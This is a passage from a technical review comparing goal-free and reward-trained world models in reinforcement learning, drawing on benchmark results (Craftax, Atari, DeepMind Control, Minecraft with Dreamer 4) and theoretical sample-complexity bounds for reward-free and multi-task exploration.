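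Curiosity-driven exploration gave the strongest results in both environments. In Craftax, many of the drives that reward an agent for visiting rare states, or for producing outcomes it can tell apart, did no better than random actions. A goal-free model reached the 51% using one of the best data-gathering policies available, and a less suitable policy would have left a wider gap.

Images alone probably don't explain the shortfall, since agents that explored from images did well with a simulated walking robot. Too little policy training probably doesn't explain it either. Keller and colleagues trained task policies inside the finished Craftax model for different lengths of time. Scores rose until 50,000 updates but were no higher at 500,000. They suggest that the model simulates familiar situations well but poorly represents the steps needed to make further progress. For example, an agent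 that has rarely crafted a stone pickaxe has little data on what it can do with one.

If so, most of the gap in Craftax comes from the data, not the loss. The Dreamer tests also suggest this, because a goal-free loss reduced performance only slightly when a reward-seeking policy gathered the data. But nobody in these studies tested that combination in Craftax, so this is an inference from other environments.

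Keller and colleagues also measured how much practice it took to make up the difference. They kept the world model and the stored data, started with a fresh policy and reward predictor, and let the agent practise the task for 500,000 steps. The agent reached a score of 15.8 with the best drive, Never Give Up, which combines novelty within an episode with novelty over the agent's lifetime. An agent trained from scratch scored 5.9 after the same amount of practice and needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8.

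Including its 5 million steps of exploration, the agent that began without reward used about 5.5 million steps, compared with 3.1 million for the other agent, or roughly 1.8 times as many. It used about a sixth as many only if the exploration is left out. The comparison is rough because Keller and colleagues didn't evaluate the two learning curves in quite the same way. Reward errors also reached the world model during practice, so the model that scored 15.8 was no longer goal-free. For a developer with one task in mind, reward-free exploration required more experience, though not by an order of magnitude.

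### Whole systems on Atari

MuZero and its successors rely on reward more heavily than any Dreamer agent, but no published test compares them with an agent whose world model is fully goal-free. They are usually compared with DreamerV3, which trains its model mostly on reconstruction but also on reward. The comparisons below are therefore between agents that depend on reward to different degrees.

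With plenty of data, DreamerV3 scores higher than MuZero overall. Hafner and colleagues report that after 200 million frames, its median across 57 Atari games was 830% of the human score, against 693% for MuZero. On the average capped at the world record, the figures are 38% and 34%. Results vary so much between games that any estimate of the gap depends heavily on which games are chosen. MuZero scored 201,154 on Beam Rider and DreamerV3 37,073, but on Private Eye MuZero scored 100 and DreamerV3 26,432.

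DreamerV3 also used less computation than MuZero. It took 7.7 days per game on one A100 graphics card, while Hafner and colleagues put MuZero at 80 accelerator-days per game in the DreamerV2 paper. The chips differ, so the tenfold ratio is approximate. But MuZero's network was smaller, with 40 million parameters against DreamerV3's 200 million. One would expect a smaller network if a reward-trained model can leave more out, though neither team was looking for the smallest model that would work.

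A model that predicts images can use far more computation than DreamerV3 if it imagines the future in pixels. SimPLe, an earlier Atari agent, generated each imagined frame in full and trained its policy on those frames. By the same paper's figures, SimPLe took 40 accelerator-days for 4 million frames and DreamerV2 took 10 for 200 million, so SimPLe used about 200 times as much computation per frame. Both agents learned from images and reward. A developer can therefore keep reconstruction as a training signal and still get most of the savings that giving up pixels might bring, as long as the model imagines in latent states.

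With very little data, the ranking changes. The Atari 100k benchmark allows 400,000 frames on each of 26 games, about two hours of play. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected the following scores in *EfficientZero V2*, with 100% as the human level. EZ-V2 is their own agent, a successor to EfficientZero.

| Agent | What trains the model | Mean (%) | Median (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Reward, value and policy | 56.2 | 22.7 |
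| DreamerV3 | Mainly images, plus reward | 112.0 | 49.0 |
| EfficientZero | Reward, value, policy and next latent state | 194.5 | 109.0 |
| BBF | Model-free agent | 224.7 | 91.7 |
| EZ-V2 | Reward, value, policy and next latent state | 242.8 | 128.6 |

MuZero is the only agent here whose model learns entirely from reward, value and policy, and it has the lowest scores. This fits the earlier point that reward carries little information, and there isn't much of it in two hours of play. EfficientZero's median is nearly five times MuZero's, but we can't attribute the whole improvement to its goal-free loss on the next latent state, because EfficientZero also calculates value targets differently. In EZ-V2, the goal-free loss has a weight of 2, compared with 1 for reward, 1 for policy and 0.25 for value. The losses are on different scales, so the weights don't measure how much each one contributes,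 but the goal-free loss is clearly more than a minor part of the training objective.

BBF doesn't plan with a world model, yet it beats DreamerV3 on both averages and EfficientZero on the mean. An agent can evidently be very sample-efficient for reasons that have little to do with whether a world model is goal-free.

EfficientZero's lead over DreamerV3 also depends on the rules of the test. According to Hafner and colleagues, EfficientZero searches before each action, replays some of its experience more often than the rest, and uses higher-resolution images of the game. It receives a signal when the player loses a life, and its scores come from separate evaluation episodes. It also resets levels early, which gives it more varied data from the same number of frames. DreamerV3 does none of these things. They think the early resets in particular make the two agents hard to compare. By their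 figures, EfficientZero used 0.6 A100-days of computation per game, about six times DreamerV3's 0.1.

### Whole systems on simulated robots

The original EfficientZero could not handle continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a joint. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested it on robots by dividing each dimension of the action into five fixed settings. EZ-V2 can handle continuous actions without this division because it samples a few candidate actions and searches among those. Wang and colleagues tested it on 20 control tasks. Depending on the task's difficulty, they gave it 50,000 or 100,000 steps when it learned from body-state inputs, and twice as many when it learned from images. Scores again run up to 1,000.

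| Agent | Mean from body state | Mean from images |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 740.9 | – |
| EZ-V2 | 723.2 | 726.1 |
| SAC (model-free) | 552.0 | – |
| DreamerV3 | 517.1 | 498.5 |

TD-MPC2 and EZ-V2 rely more on reward than DreamerV3 does, and they score more than 200 points higher. Most of this lead must come from something other than ignoring irrelevant detail, at least when the input is body state. Body state is a short list of joint positions and speeds, and nearly all of it matters for control, so ignoring irrelevant detail should help much more with images. But EZ-V2's lead over DreamerV3 is only slightly larger with images (228 points) than with body state (206 points). Even SAC, which has no world model, does better than DreamerV3 on body state.

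More data narrows the gap and can reverse it. Hafner and colleagues gave each agent a million steps and found that DreamerV3 matched TD-MPC2 from body-state inputs and beat it from images. Wang and colleagues also report that EZ-V2's lead shrinks with more data.

The published scores give a rough upper limit on how much extra data DreamerV3 needs to match EZ-V2. In the 2023 preprint, DreamerV3 averages 786 on the 20 visual tasks after a million frames. EZ-V2 averaged 726 with budgets of 200,000 and 400,000 frames, since Wang and colleagues count every two frames as one step. DreamerV3 therefore passed EZ-V2's average with 2.5 to 5 times as much data, and may have done so before the end of its run. A difference of that size matters mainly to developers who have to collect data on real robots.

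Computation doesn't closely track reliance on reward either. Hafner and colleagues report that TD-MPC2 took 1.3 days to train from body state and 8.0 days from images. The preprint lists only 0.1 GPU-days for training DreamerV3's 12-million-parameter model on the visual tasks, though the two figures for images come from different rounds of experiments. TD-MPC2 simulates 9,216 latent states before each decision and EZ-V2 simulates 32, while DreamerV3 doesn't plan at all when it acts. On the Walker Run task, Wang and colleagues measured 36 billion operations per decision for TD-MPC2 and 47 million for EZ-V2, a ratio of more than 700. Both agents are trained heavily on reward and score about the same, and the computation needed to run them depends far more on the planner than on the loss.

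### How much of the lead comes from search

Wang and colleagues ran a test that helps explain EZ-V2's advantage. On seven of the control tasks, they replaced its search with an older method from Sampled MuZero, a version of MuZero for continuous actions, and kept the same loss function. The table below shows the average scores of both versions and DreamerV3 on those tasks.

| Agent | Seven tasks from body state | Seven tasks from images |
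|---|---|---|
| EZ-V2 | 749 | 640 |
| EZ-V2 with the older search | 497 | 457 |
| DreamerV3 | 435 | 387 |

With the older search, EZ-V2 lost about 80% of its lead over DreamerV3 on tasks using body state and 73% on tasks using images. The biggest drop was on Quadruped Walk from body state, where its score fell from 926 to 255, compared with DreamerV3's 256. A developer who saw only the headline scores could therefore credit the reward-trained model with an advantage that came mostly from a better search for choosing actions.

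The test doesn't prove that the loss contributes only the remaining quarter or so. In EZ-V2 the search also produces the policy and value targets that train the model, so a worse search also makes the model worse. Wang and colleagues chose these seven tasks to test parts of their own agent, not to compare it with Dreamer. Still, the result makes it hard to treat the 200-point lead as a measure of how much a goal-free loss hurts performance.

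### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

Differences other than search could also be mistaken for an effect of reward. Hafner and colleagues found that replaying more informative experiences more often improves DreamerV3 too, but left this out to keep the agent simple, so rivals that use it have an advantage that DreamerV3 could have had. Hafner and colleagues also found that DreamerV3 needs less experience if it makes more updates per step or has a larger network. Wang and colleagues compared EZ-V2 with a small version of DreamerV3, which averaged 112% on Atari 100k. The 200-million-parameter version in the preprint averaged 125%, although the median was 49% for both.

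Tuning is harder to adjust for. DreamerV3 uses the same settings for most purposes, while the methods it is compared with are often specialized. TD-MPC2's code, for example, randomly alters its training images and feeds the network several frames at once. Hafner and colleagues say that both techniques are crucial to its results from images and that the TD-MPC2 paper doesn't mention them. An ablation can be unfair in the opposite direction. DreamerV2's settings were chosen for an agent that learns from both images and reward, and nobody retuned them for a model that learns from only one.

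A clean comparison would use one agent and vary whether its world model learns from reward errors and whether a reward-seeking policy collects its data, which gives four versions. The DreamerV2 tests cover the two with a reward-seeking policy. Keller and colleagues compare the version that uses reward for neither purpose with the one that uses it for both. The missing version has a world model that learns from reward errors and a curiosity-driven policy that collects the data. Without results for all four in the same environment, we can't say how much of the 49-point shortfall in Craftax comes from the loss, the data, or their interaction.

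The researchers would have to keep the network, the planner, the replay method, the number of updates and the rules of the environment the same, and tune each version equally. They would also need to report scores at several amounts of training data, because agents that tie after 200 million frames may have learned at very different speeds. They would need to test several model sizes, since the theory predicts the largest savings for models too small to represent everything. Some of the scenes should be cluttered, because most of the games and robots in this section have plain backgrounds, which are easy to reconstruct, and DreamerV3 does far worse when a video plays behind the robot.

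Until someone runs that comparison, the tests within a single agent deserve the most weight. They suggest that, for one task with a plain background, removing reward from the loss lowers performance only slightly, but that collecting the training data without using reward can lower it a lot if the rewarding parts of the environment are hard to reach.

| Comparison | Where reward's influence differs | Gap found |
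|---|---|---|
| DreamerV2 with and without reward errors, 55 Atari games, 200 million frames (Hafner and colleagues) | Loss only | Almost none: median 164% with reward, 168% without |
| DreamerV3 with and without reward and value errors, 14 tasks (Hafner and colleagues) | Loss only | Reward helps on some tasks, but reconstruction matters more |
| Intrinsic drives against task training, 25 robot tasks from body state, 1 million steps (Keller and colleagues) | Loss and data | None for many drives, on an average that leaves out the extremes |
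| Intrinsic drives against task training, Craftax from images, 5 million steps (Keller and colleagues) | Loss and data | Best combination reaches 51% of the task-trained score |
| MuZero against DreamerV3, 57 Atari games, 200 million frames (Hafner and colleagues) | Loss, along with search, model size and computation | DreamerV3 ahead: median 830% to 693% |
| EfficientZero against DreamerV3, 26 Atari games, 400,000 frames (Wang and colleagues) | Loss, along with search, replay and level resets | EfficientZero ahead: median 109% to 49% |
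| EZ-V2 against DreamerV3, 20 robot tasks, 50,000 to 200,000 steps (Wang and colleagues) | Loss, along with search, value targets and tuning | EZ-V2 ahead: 723 to 517 from body state, 726 to 499 from images |
| TD-MPC2 against DreamerV3, 20 robot tasks, 1 million steps (Hafner and colleagues) | Loss, along with planning and image processing | Level from body state; DreamerV3 ahead from images |

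## What changes when one model must serve many tasks?

A decision-aware model saves resources by leaving out whatever its task doesn't need. A second task may need some of what was left out, and then the developer has to collect more data or train another model. A goal-free model can serve the second task as it is, provided it predicts well in the situations that task leads to. Goal-free models should therefore compare more favourably as the number of tasks grows. How many tasks it takes for them to become the better choice depends heavily on what the developer knows about the tasks in advance.

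### The cost of preparing for any reward

Theorists have studied this most precisely in environments small enough to fit in a table. An environment has S states and A actions, and the agent acts in episodes of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It must find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. Theorists count how many episodes it has to collect to do this.

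In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) introduced a version of this problem in which the agent collects all its data before it learns the reward. Their algorithm first learns policies for reaching each state it can reach with reasonable probability, then follows them and records what happens. It uses these records to estimate a transition table, which is a goal-free world model. When someone reveals a reward, the agent plans with the table and collects no more data. The same table has to work for every possible reward, including one chosen by someone who has seen the data.

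Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of episodes the agent needs is

- S²AH³/ε² if it must be ready for any reward
- SAH³/ε² if it knows the one reward from the start, for small ε.

Earlier algorithms achieved the first figure. Ridel and Cohen (2026) proved in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* that no algorithm can do better in the hardest environments.

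The ratio of the two figures is S, the number of states. With 1,000 states, preparing for any reward takes about 1,000 times as much data as learning one task, so a developer with fewer than about 1,000 tasks would need less data to learn each one separately. With the same 1,000 states, 10 actions, 10 steps per episode and a permitted error of 0.2, the figures are 250 million episodes for one known reward and 250 billion for any reward.

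Planning for any reward takes roughly S times as many samples as planning for one, where S is the number of possible next states. An agent with one reward needs only a single number for each action, the average value of the states it may lead to. If the agent must handle any reward, it has to estimate the probability of every possible next state closely enough to plan with.

Jin and colleagues built an environment that makes this as hard as possible. From one state, each action leads to one of many end states with almost equal probability. A reward could fall on any group of those end states, so the agent has to detect small departures from equal probability across all of them. They placed many such states at the ends of a branching tree, and the agent has to repeat this work at each one. Ridel and Cohen also let the agent wait before entering the tree and let the probabilities change from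 one step to the next, which added another factor of H.

Most real environments are more regular than this tree, where nothing the agent learns at one end helps it at another. A driver who learns how a wet road affects braking on one street has learned something about all the others.

### When the tasks come from a fixed list

Few developers need a good policy for every conceivable reward. A robot maker may have a list of 1,000 household jobs, or expect later jobs to come from such a list. In this easier case, which theorists call reward-agnostic exploration, the agent still explores without seeing rewards, but the later reward comes from a limited set that doesn't depend on the data.

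Fixing the list of rewards before collecting the data removes most of the difficulty. Any estimated table contains random errors, and someone who chooses the reward afterwards can pick one for which those errors add up in the worst way. Rewards listed in advance can't be chosen this way, so the agent only needs enough data to make a bad result unlikely for each of them. The amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of the list's length.

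Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, proved such a result for N fixed tasks. Their algorithm, UCBZero, explores by heading for actions it has seldom tried. The number of episodes it needs is at most of the order of

(log N + ι) SAH⁵/ε²

where ι is a logarithm that appears even when there is only one task. In the example above, ι would be about 35 for an agent that collects a billion episodes and accepts a 5% chance of failure. Going from one task to 1,000 adds about 7, so the bound rises by only a fifth. If the agent instead learned the 1,000 tasks separately, using the version of the algorithm that follows reward, the bound would be 1,000 times as high as for one task.

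For a single task, UCBZero has the same bound as that reward-following version. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pursuing reward during exploration may not speed up learning, and may help only an agent that needs to score well while it learns. UCBZero doesn't build a world model, so their result concerns how the agent collects data. But they also show that the data are good enough to estimate a world model accurately.

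UCBZero's bound has a factor of H⁵, compared with H³ for the best algorithms that know the reward. An algorithm that Li and colleagues published in 2024 already matches the H³, but only when ε is extremely small. Ridel and Cohen relaxed that condition. For a set of rewards whose size is at most polynomial in S, A and H, their algorithm needs on the order of

SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε

episodes. The first term is the same as for one known reward, so the penalty for not knowing the reward has gone from the leading term. However, the second term still contains S², and it is smaller than the first only when ε is below 1/(SH). With 1,000 states and 10 steps, that means an error below 0.0001 on a total reward of up to 10, which is far more accuracy than most developers need.

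The table below divides each bound by SAH³/ε², the bound for one known reward, with S = 1,000 and H = 10. Each entry is therefore about the number of tasks at which shared exploration needs as much data as learning every task separately. The figures are rough because they leave out constants and logarithms.

| Permitted error ε | Any reward | Limited set, Ridel and Cohen | Fixed list, UCBZero |
|---|---|---|---|
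| 0.2 | 1,000 | 2,001 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 101 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 11 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 2 | 100 |

In this example, limiting the rewards lowers the break-even point from 1,000 tasks to between 2 and 100. The true figure could be lower, because the last two columns are upper bounds on what particular algorithms need. Ridel and Cohen note that a gap remains between their bound and the best known lower bound when the permitted error is large.

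### Why the bounds don't carry over to neural networks

An agent that uses a table learns nothing about one state from experience of another. Treating every possible 64 × 64 colour image as a separate state would give S, the number of states, almost 30,000 digits. An agent that had to visit every state could not learn anything. Neural networks can learn from images because they treat similar images alike.

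In a linear environment, a known function describes each state and action by d numbers, called features, and the reward and the probability of each next state are weighted sums of those features. In *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022) gave an algorithm that prepares for any reward with on the order of d²H⁵/ε² episodes. They also proved that in the hardest linear environments, even an agent that knows the reward needs at least d²H²/ε² episodes. Both bounds grow with d², so the extra episodes needed to prepare for any reward no longer grow with the size of the environment.

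The paper's title slightly overstates the result, because the two bounds still differ by a factor of H³. With 10 steps per episode this is again 1,000, and the bounds don't settle how much of that gap is real. It is also discouraging that the penalty disappears because knowing the reward helps less, not because preparing for any reward takes less data. A table is a special case of a linear environment, with d = SA, and in a table the data needed to learn to maximize one known reward grows only with d. In the hardest linear environments it grows with d².

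The main weakness of the linear theory, when applied to neural networks, is that it assumes the features are given. A network has to learn its features, and reward affects a world model largely by changing which features it learns. The theory therefore leaves out much of the difference between a goal-free loss and a decision-aware one.

The table-based theory has a similar problem with structure. Its penalty for the corridor with the noisy screen would be 2,560, the number of states, although a goal-free model that treats each bit separately is only about a third larger than the value-equivalent one. Both theories also count only episodes, not how large a network has to be or how much computation it takes to plan for each new reward.

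The bounds still show which conditions matter. Preparing for every possible reward can take a lot of resources, while preparing for a long but fixed list may take only slightly more than preparing for one task. But a developer can't use the bounds to determine whether the break-even point for a particular robot is 3 tasks or 300.

### How MuZero's model copes with unfamiliar policies

Experiments can measure how well a reward-trained network performs outside the task it was trained on. MuZero is a natural test case because its loss trains it to predict correct values only for its current policy, and a new task would normally require a different one.

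In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 agents on cart-pole, 30 on Lunar Lander (a spacecraft-landing task) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They removed the randomness from Lunar Lander so that every action had a fixed result in all three environments. Training ran for 100,000 steps on cart-pole, a million on Lunar Lander and 500,000 on Breakout. They compared the total reward each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward those actions earned.

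MuZero's models were very accurate over short stretches when they evaluated the agent's own policy, but their errors grew with the length of the prediction, even within the 5 or 10 steps used in training. So by the strict definition, MuZero's model was not value equivalent even for the policy that had collected its data.

He and colleagues next tried every possible sequence of eight actions in cart-pole, and every sequence of four in the other two environments. In all three environments and throughout training, the less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error.

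A sensible agent would never choose many of those sequences, so the researchers also tested policies worth evaluating. They saved each agent at several points in training and used the model from one point to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own point in training. In cart-pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the better policies that the same agents learned later. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies to earn noticeably different rewards. When the researchers extended the predictions to 50 steps, the errors were much larger and the mismatch was clearer.

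These errors limited what the agents could achieve by planning. Normally, MuZero's policy network suggests promising actions to the search. He and colleagues removed this guidance, so the search treated all actions alike, and they estimated the value of positions by playing random actions inside the model. The search still worked to some extent in cart-pole, though much less well than with a perfect model, but it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the guidance restored, planning improved on the policy network alone in cart-pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

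The guidance seems to help partly by keeping the search away from the model's mistakes. In cart-pole, the guided search stayed closer to actions the agent would normally take, and the model predicted the rewards of those actions more accurately. Reusing the model for another task would remove this protection, because the policy network would still steer the search toward actions that suit the original task.

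All these tests used new policies under the same reward. A new task would probably be harder, since MuZero would also need to predict a reward it wasn't trained on, from a hidden state that may omit the relevant information. However, He and colleagues didn't run the same tests on a goal-free model. MuZero's agents collected data mostly along the paths they already preferred, so a model trained to predict images from those data would also have had few examples of unusual actions. The results are good evidence that a MuZero model is hard to reuse, but they don't show how much of the difficulty comes from its loss and how much from its data. He and colleagues suspect that models trained to reconstruct observations or predict the next latent state would generalise better when data are scarce, because these losses give the network more information.

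### A shared world model for robot tasks

Zhang, Huang and Du (2026), in *World Action Planner*, tested a goal-free model on tasks it was not built for. They trained a video model to predict what a robot's cameras will show if the robot moves in a given way. A separate vision-language model, which interprets images and text, proposes an action and corrects it after checking the predicted video. It then compares the predicted videos for several nearby actions and picks the best action. The video model's loss contains no reward, and the vision-language model determines what counts as success.

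They also give a theoretical reason to share one model. In their setting, the tasks have the same dynamics but different rewards, and each learner receives K training episodes in total. For an environment that fits in a table, they compare a planner that explores without reward with an imitation learner that copies an expert. To get within ε of the best possible reward,

- the planner needs at most on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, however many tasks there are
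- the imitation learner needs at least on the order of HSC/ε episodes in the worst case, where C is the number of tasks.

Each transition the system explores improves the planner's model for every task, whereas an expert's action provides information only about the task the expert was doing. Planning therefore does not need more data as the number of tasks grows, but it does need more computation, because the system has to plan afresh for each task.

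The planner's bound is lower only when C is greater than about H⁴SA/ε. For the example with 1,000 states, 10 actions, 10 steps and an error of 0.2, this means 500 million tasks. Using the best known bound for reward-free exploration, with H³ in place of H⁵, would lower this to 5 million. The threshold is so high partly because expert demonstrations show the learner what to do. An agent trained on reward has to find good actions for itself, so these thresholds do not apply to comparisons with reward-trained models.

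The result also depends on the planner's ability to score any new task. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the planner had to learn each task's reward separately from samples, and the tasks had nothing in common, it would face the same lower bound as the imitation learner. A goal-free model therefore needs an efficient way to specify each task. Their vision-language model provides one for jobs such as putting a can in a basket, where a picture of the final scene shows whether the robot has succeeded.

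The most informative comparison in the experiments is with a version that used the same vision-language model but acted without predicted video. The table gives success rates in percent for both versions and for π₀.₅, a leading imitation policy.

| System | Familiar tasks joined together | New layouts | New simulated tasks | New real-robot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Action Planner | 72.0 | 82.0 | 78.0 | 65.0 |
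| Same planner without predicted video | 42.0 | 37.7 | 40.0 | 10.0 |
| π₀.₅ | 9.6 | 1.7 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

The world model raised the success rate by at least 30 percentage points in every column. For the new simulated tasks, the researchers trained it on 50 exploratory runs in the new environment. For the real robot, they used 10 failed attempts to put a green can into a basket, and the model could then predict successful placements it had never seen. The real-robot figures come from only 40 trials, but the difference between 26 successes and 4 is too large to be due to chance.

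This is good evidence that one model with a goal-free loss can support tasks outside its training data. It doesn't measure how well goal-free models compete with reward-trained ones, because no system in the comparison used a reward-trained world model. The data also weren't entirely free of goals, since they included the robot's failed attempts at the task.

### Why an agent with many goals needs a world model

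A developer could also avoid separate models by training one agent to pursue many different goals. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that such an agent can't leave most of the environment out of what it learns if its goals are sufficiently varied and involve many steps. It may therefore lose the efficiency of training for reward.

Their theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ, meaning its chance of achieving any goal of depth n or less is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

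The proof uses the agent's choices to recover the transition probabilities. Suppose an outsider wants to know how often the commuter's bridge is jammed. The outsider asks the agent to choose a goal for its next 50 crossings, either to meet at most k jams or to meet more than k. The agent must signal its choice with its first action, such as turning the radio on or leaving it off. If the bridge is jammed one day in five, a competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is 5 and "at most k" when k is 15. The outsider tries different values of k, finds that the agent switches at around 10, and infers a jam probability of about 10/50, or 0.2.

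The agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of each true transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the bridge example, each crossing counts as two subgoals and the first action as one more, so n = 101. With a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.06. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one would reveal the probability to within 0.18, and deeper goals would reduce the error further. But for a rare event, such as an accident that happens once in 1,000 crossings, the bound allows an error of about 0.005. That is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may contain no information about the accident's probability.

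Richens and colleagues also showed that the result does not hold for agents that care only about the immediate effect of their next action. Such an agent can act perfectly without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities, because it only needs to know which action is best for each goal.

They tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions, but the researchers could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, has since extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. He also showed that the agent doesn't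 need to be competent at so many goals, because goals with only two alternatives are enough.

Whatever its training loss, an agent that can reach such a wide range of goals must have learned about as much as a model that predicts the environment's next state. The theorem shows only that this information is in the agent's policy, not that the agent contains a separate world model or plans with one.

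The variety of the goals matters more than their number. The goals in the proof can refer to any state of the environment, including details no customer would ask about. In the corridor with the noisy screen, a developer might have 1,000 tasks that all depend only on the agent's position. The value functions for those tasks can differ in at most 10 independent ways, because there are only 10 positions, and the 100-entry model that leaves out the screen would serve them all. A shared decision-aware model can therefore stay smaller than a goal-free one across many tasks, as long as none of them depends on details it leaves out, such as the screen.

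Richens and colleagues think their method could improve safety by extracting a world model from a capable agent. Unlike the goal-free designs, this approach would require the developer to build the agent first. It could also be slow, because an environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10 million transition probabilities to recover.

### A break-even formula

A simple formula shows what a developer would need to measure. Suppose there are N tasks, and let

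- G be the cost of building one shared goal-free model, including its data
- g be the extra cost of using it for each task, such as learning the reward and training a policy inside the model
- T be the cost of training a separate reward-based model and policy for one task.

The shared model costs G + Ng in total, and the separate models cost NT. If g is less than T, the shared model is cheaper when

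N > G / (T − g)

If g is equal to T or greater, the shared model never pays for itself.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company needs 10 million miles of driving data to train a goal-free model of city traffic, plus 0.2 million miles for each task, such as delivering parcels or collecting passengers. A separate reward-trained model needs 1.2 million miles per task. The two approaches need the same amount of data at 10/(1.2 − 0.2) = 10 tasks, and with more tasks the goal-free model needs less. If each task took 0.7 million miles with the goal-free model, the two approaches would need equal data at 20 tasks.

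The table-based bound for any reward is the special case where G = S × T and g = 0, so the break-even point is S tasks. Experiments can suggest much lower figures. In the Craftax comparison, G was 5 million steps, g was 500,000 and T was about 3.1 million. The break-even point would be two tasks if other tasks in the game took the same numbers of steps. However, the model was no longer goal-free after the practice.

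G, g and T have to be measured in the same unit, and the answer may depend on which unit is used. A shared model may save data after a few tasks but never save computation, if planning with it takes enough computation to make g larger than T. G may also be much smaller for a developer who can start from a large pretrained model.

T is easy to overestimate, because a developer with many tasks can score old episodes again with a new reward, or train one network for reward on several related tasks together. In the driving example, if these methods cut T from 1.2 to 0.7 million miles, the break-even point would again be 20 tasks. Both approaches must also reach the performance the developer needs. If the goal-free model has too little experience of the situations that matter for a task, it may never reach that performance, however many tasks share its training miles.

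## Does the gap persist in large models?

Training for reward should help most when a model is too small to represent everything, so the gap could close in larger networks. In the corridor with the noisy screen, for example, a goal-free model is at no disadvantage once it has room for its 132 table entries. But real environments contain far more irrelevant detail than eight random bits, and a goal-free model with room for that detail still needs data and computation to learn it.

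No published test compares a large goal-free model with a large value-equivalent one. The nearest evidence comes from Dreamer 4, smaller models built at several sizes, and language models, which learn first by prediction and then from reward.

### How Dreamer 4 separates prediction from reward

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduces Dreamer 4, whose world model has 2 billion parameters, ten times as many as DreamerV3. A tokenizer with 400 million parameters compresses each video frame into a set of tokens, which are short lists of numbers. A transformer with 1.6 billion parameters predicts the next frame's tokens from earlier frames and actions. The agent learned entirely from 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play. Its task was to obtain a diamond, starting with nothing, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse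 and keyboard actions.

Training had three phases:

1. The tokenizer learned to reconstruct frames from partly hidden images, and the transformer learned to predict what comes next. Neither used rewards or tasks.
2. The researchers added task tokens, which tell the network which of 20 tasks to attempt. From these tokens, small output networks learned to predict the players' actions and the rewards for completing each task.
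3. The policy practised inside the world model, with the learned reward predictor keeping score. Only the policy and value networks changed, and the transformer stayed frozen.

In the second phase, a restriction on attention keeps the task out of the model's predictions. Attention is the step in which a transformer's tokens gather information from one another. The task tokens can attend to the tokens that represent the world, but the world tokens can't attend to the task tokens. Without this restriction, the model might learn that iron tends to turn up whenever the task is to find iron, whatever the agent does. With it, the task can affect the predicted future only through the agent's actions.

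The other detail is that half the training sequences were sampled evenly from the whole dataset, and half showed a player completing one of the tasks. The policy learned to copy the players in the successful half. The loss for predicting the next frame used only the evenly sampled half, to avoid overly optimistic predictions, just as a commuter's model trained only on trips that arrived on time would predict a clear bridge every morning.

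Hafner and colleagues made both choices to improve the agent's performance, not its safety. If a world model's predictions are biased toward outcomes that the policy is rewarded for, the policy learns little that works outside the model. Keeping goals out of the predictions therefore helps performance, at least in this respect.

However, the world model is strictly goal-free only until the end of the first phase. In the second phase, the losses for predicting actions and rewards train the transformer along with the loss for predicting frames. The attention rule keeps the task out of the model's inputs, but the action and reward losses can still change what its weights represent.

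### How well Dreamer 4 works

The researchers tested each agent in 1,000 hour-long episodes, each in a new random world. The table shows how far three of the agents got toward obtaining a diamond. Items later on the path are harder to obtain.

| Agent | Training | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| VPT (finetuned) | Copies players, using 270,000 hours of web video with machine-made action labels | Sticks 53% |
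| Gemma 3 agent | Copies players, starting from a pretrained vision-language model | Iron pickaxe 11% |
| Dreamer 4 | Practises inside its world model | Over 90% for items up to the stone pickaxe, iron pickaxe 29%, diamond 0.7% |

A rate of 0.7% is about seven diamonds in 1,000 attempts, so Dreamer 4 can do the whole task but rarely does. The iron pickaxe is a better basis for comparison because it has more successes, roughly 290 against 110.

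Another version of the agent started from the trained world model and learned to copy players, but never practised inside the model. It did better than the Gemma 3 agent, even though Gemma 3 had learned from far more data with far more computation. Learning to predict Minecraft video had evidently produced features useful for choosing actions in the game, although the second phase may have adapted those features to the tasks. Practice inside the model improved the results further, most of all for the hardest items.

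Dreamer 4 also needed few action labels. Hafner and colleagues trained versions on all the video but hid most of the recorded actions. They measured how accurately each version predicted the effects of actions, on a scale from 0% for a model trained without actions to 100% for one trained with all of them. With 10 hours of labels, the model reached 53% on a measure of pixel error and 75% on a measure of image structure. With 100 hours, about 4% of the total, it reached 85% and 100%. When the labels came only from the game's ordinary landscape, the model still reached 76% and 80% when tested in two other dimensions, which look very different and which it had seen only in unlabeled video.

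This matters for cost because a goal-free model can learn from video without action or reward labels, whereas MuZero can't. But these tests measured how accurately the model predicted images, not whether an agent could mine successfully, and the agent that found diamonds was trained with all the action labels.

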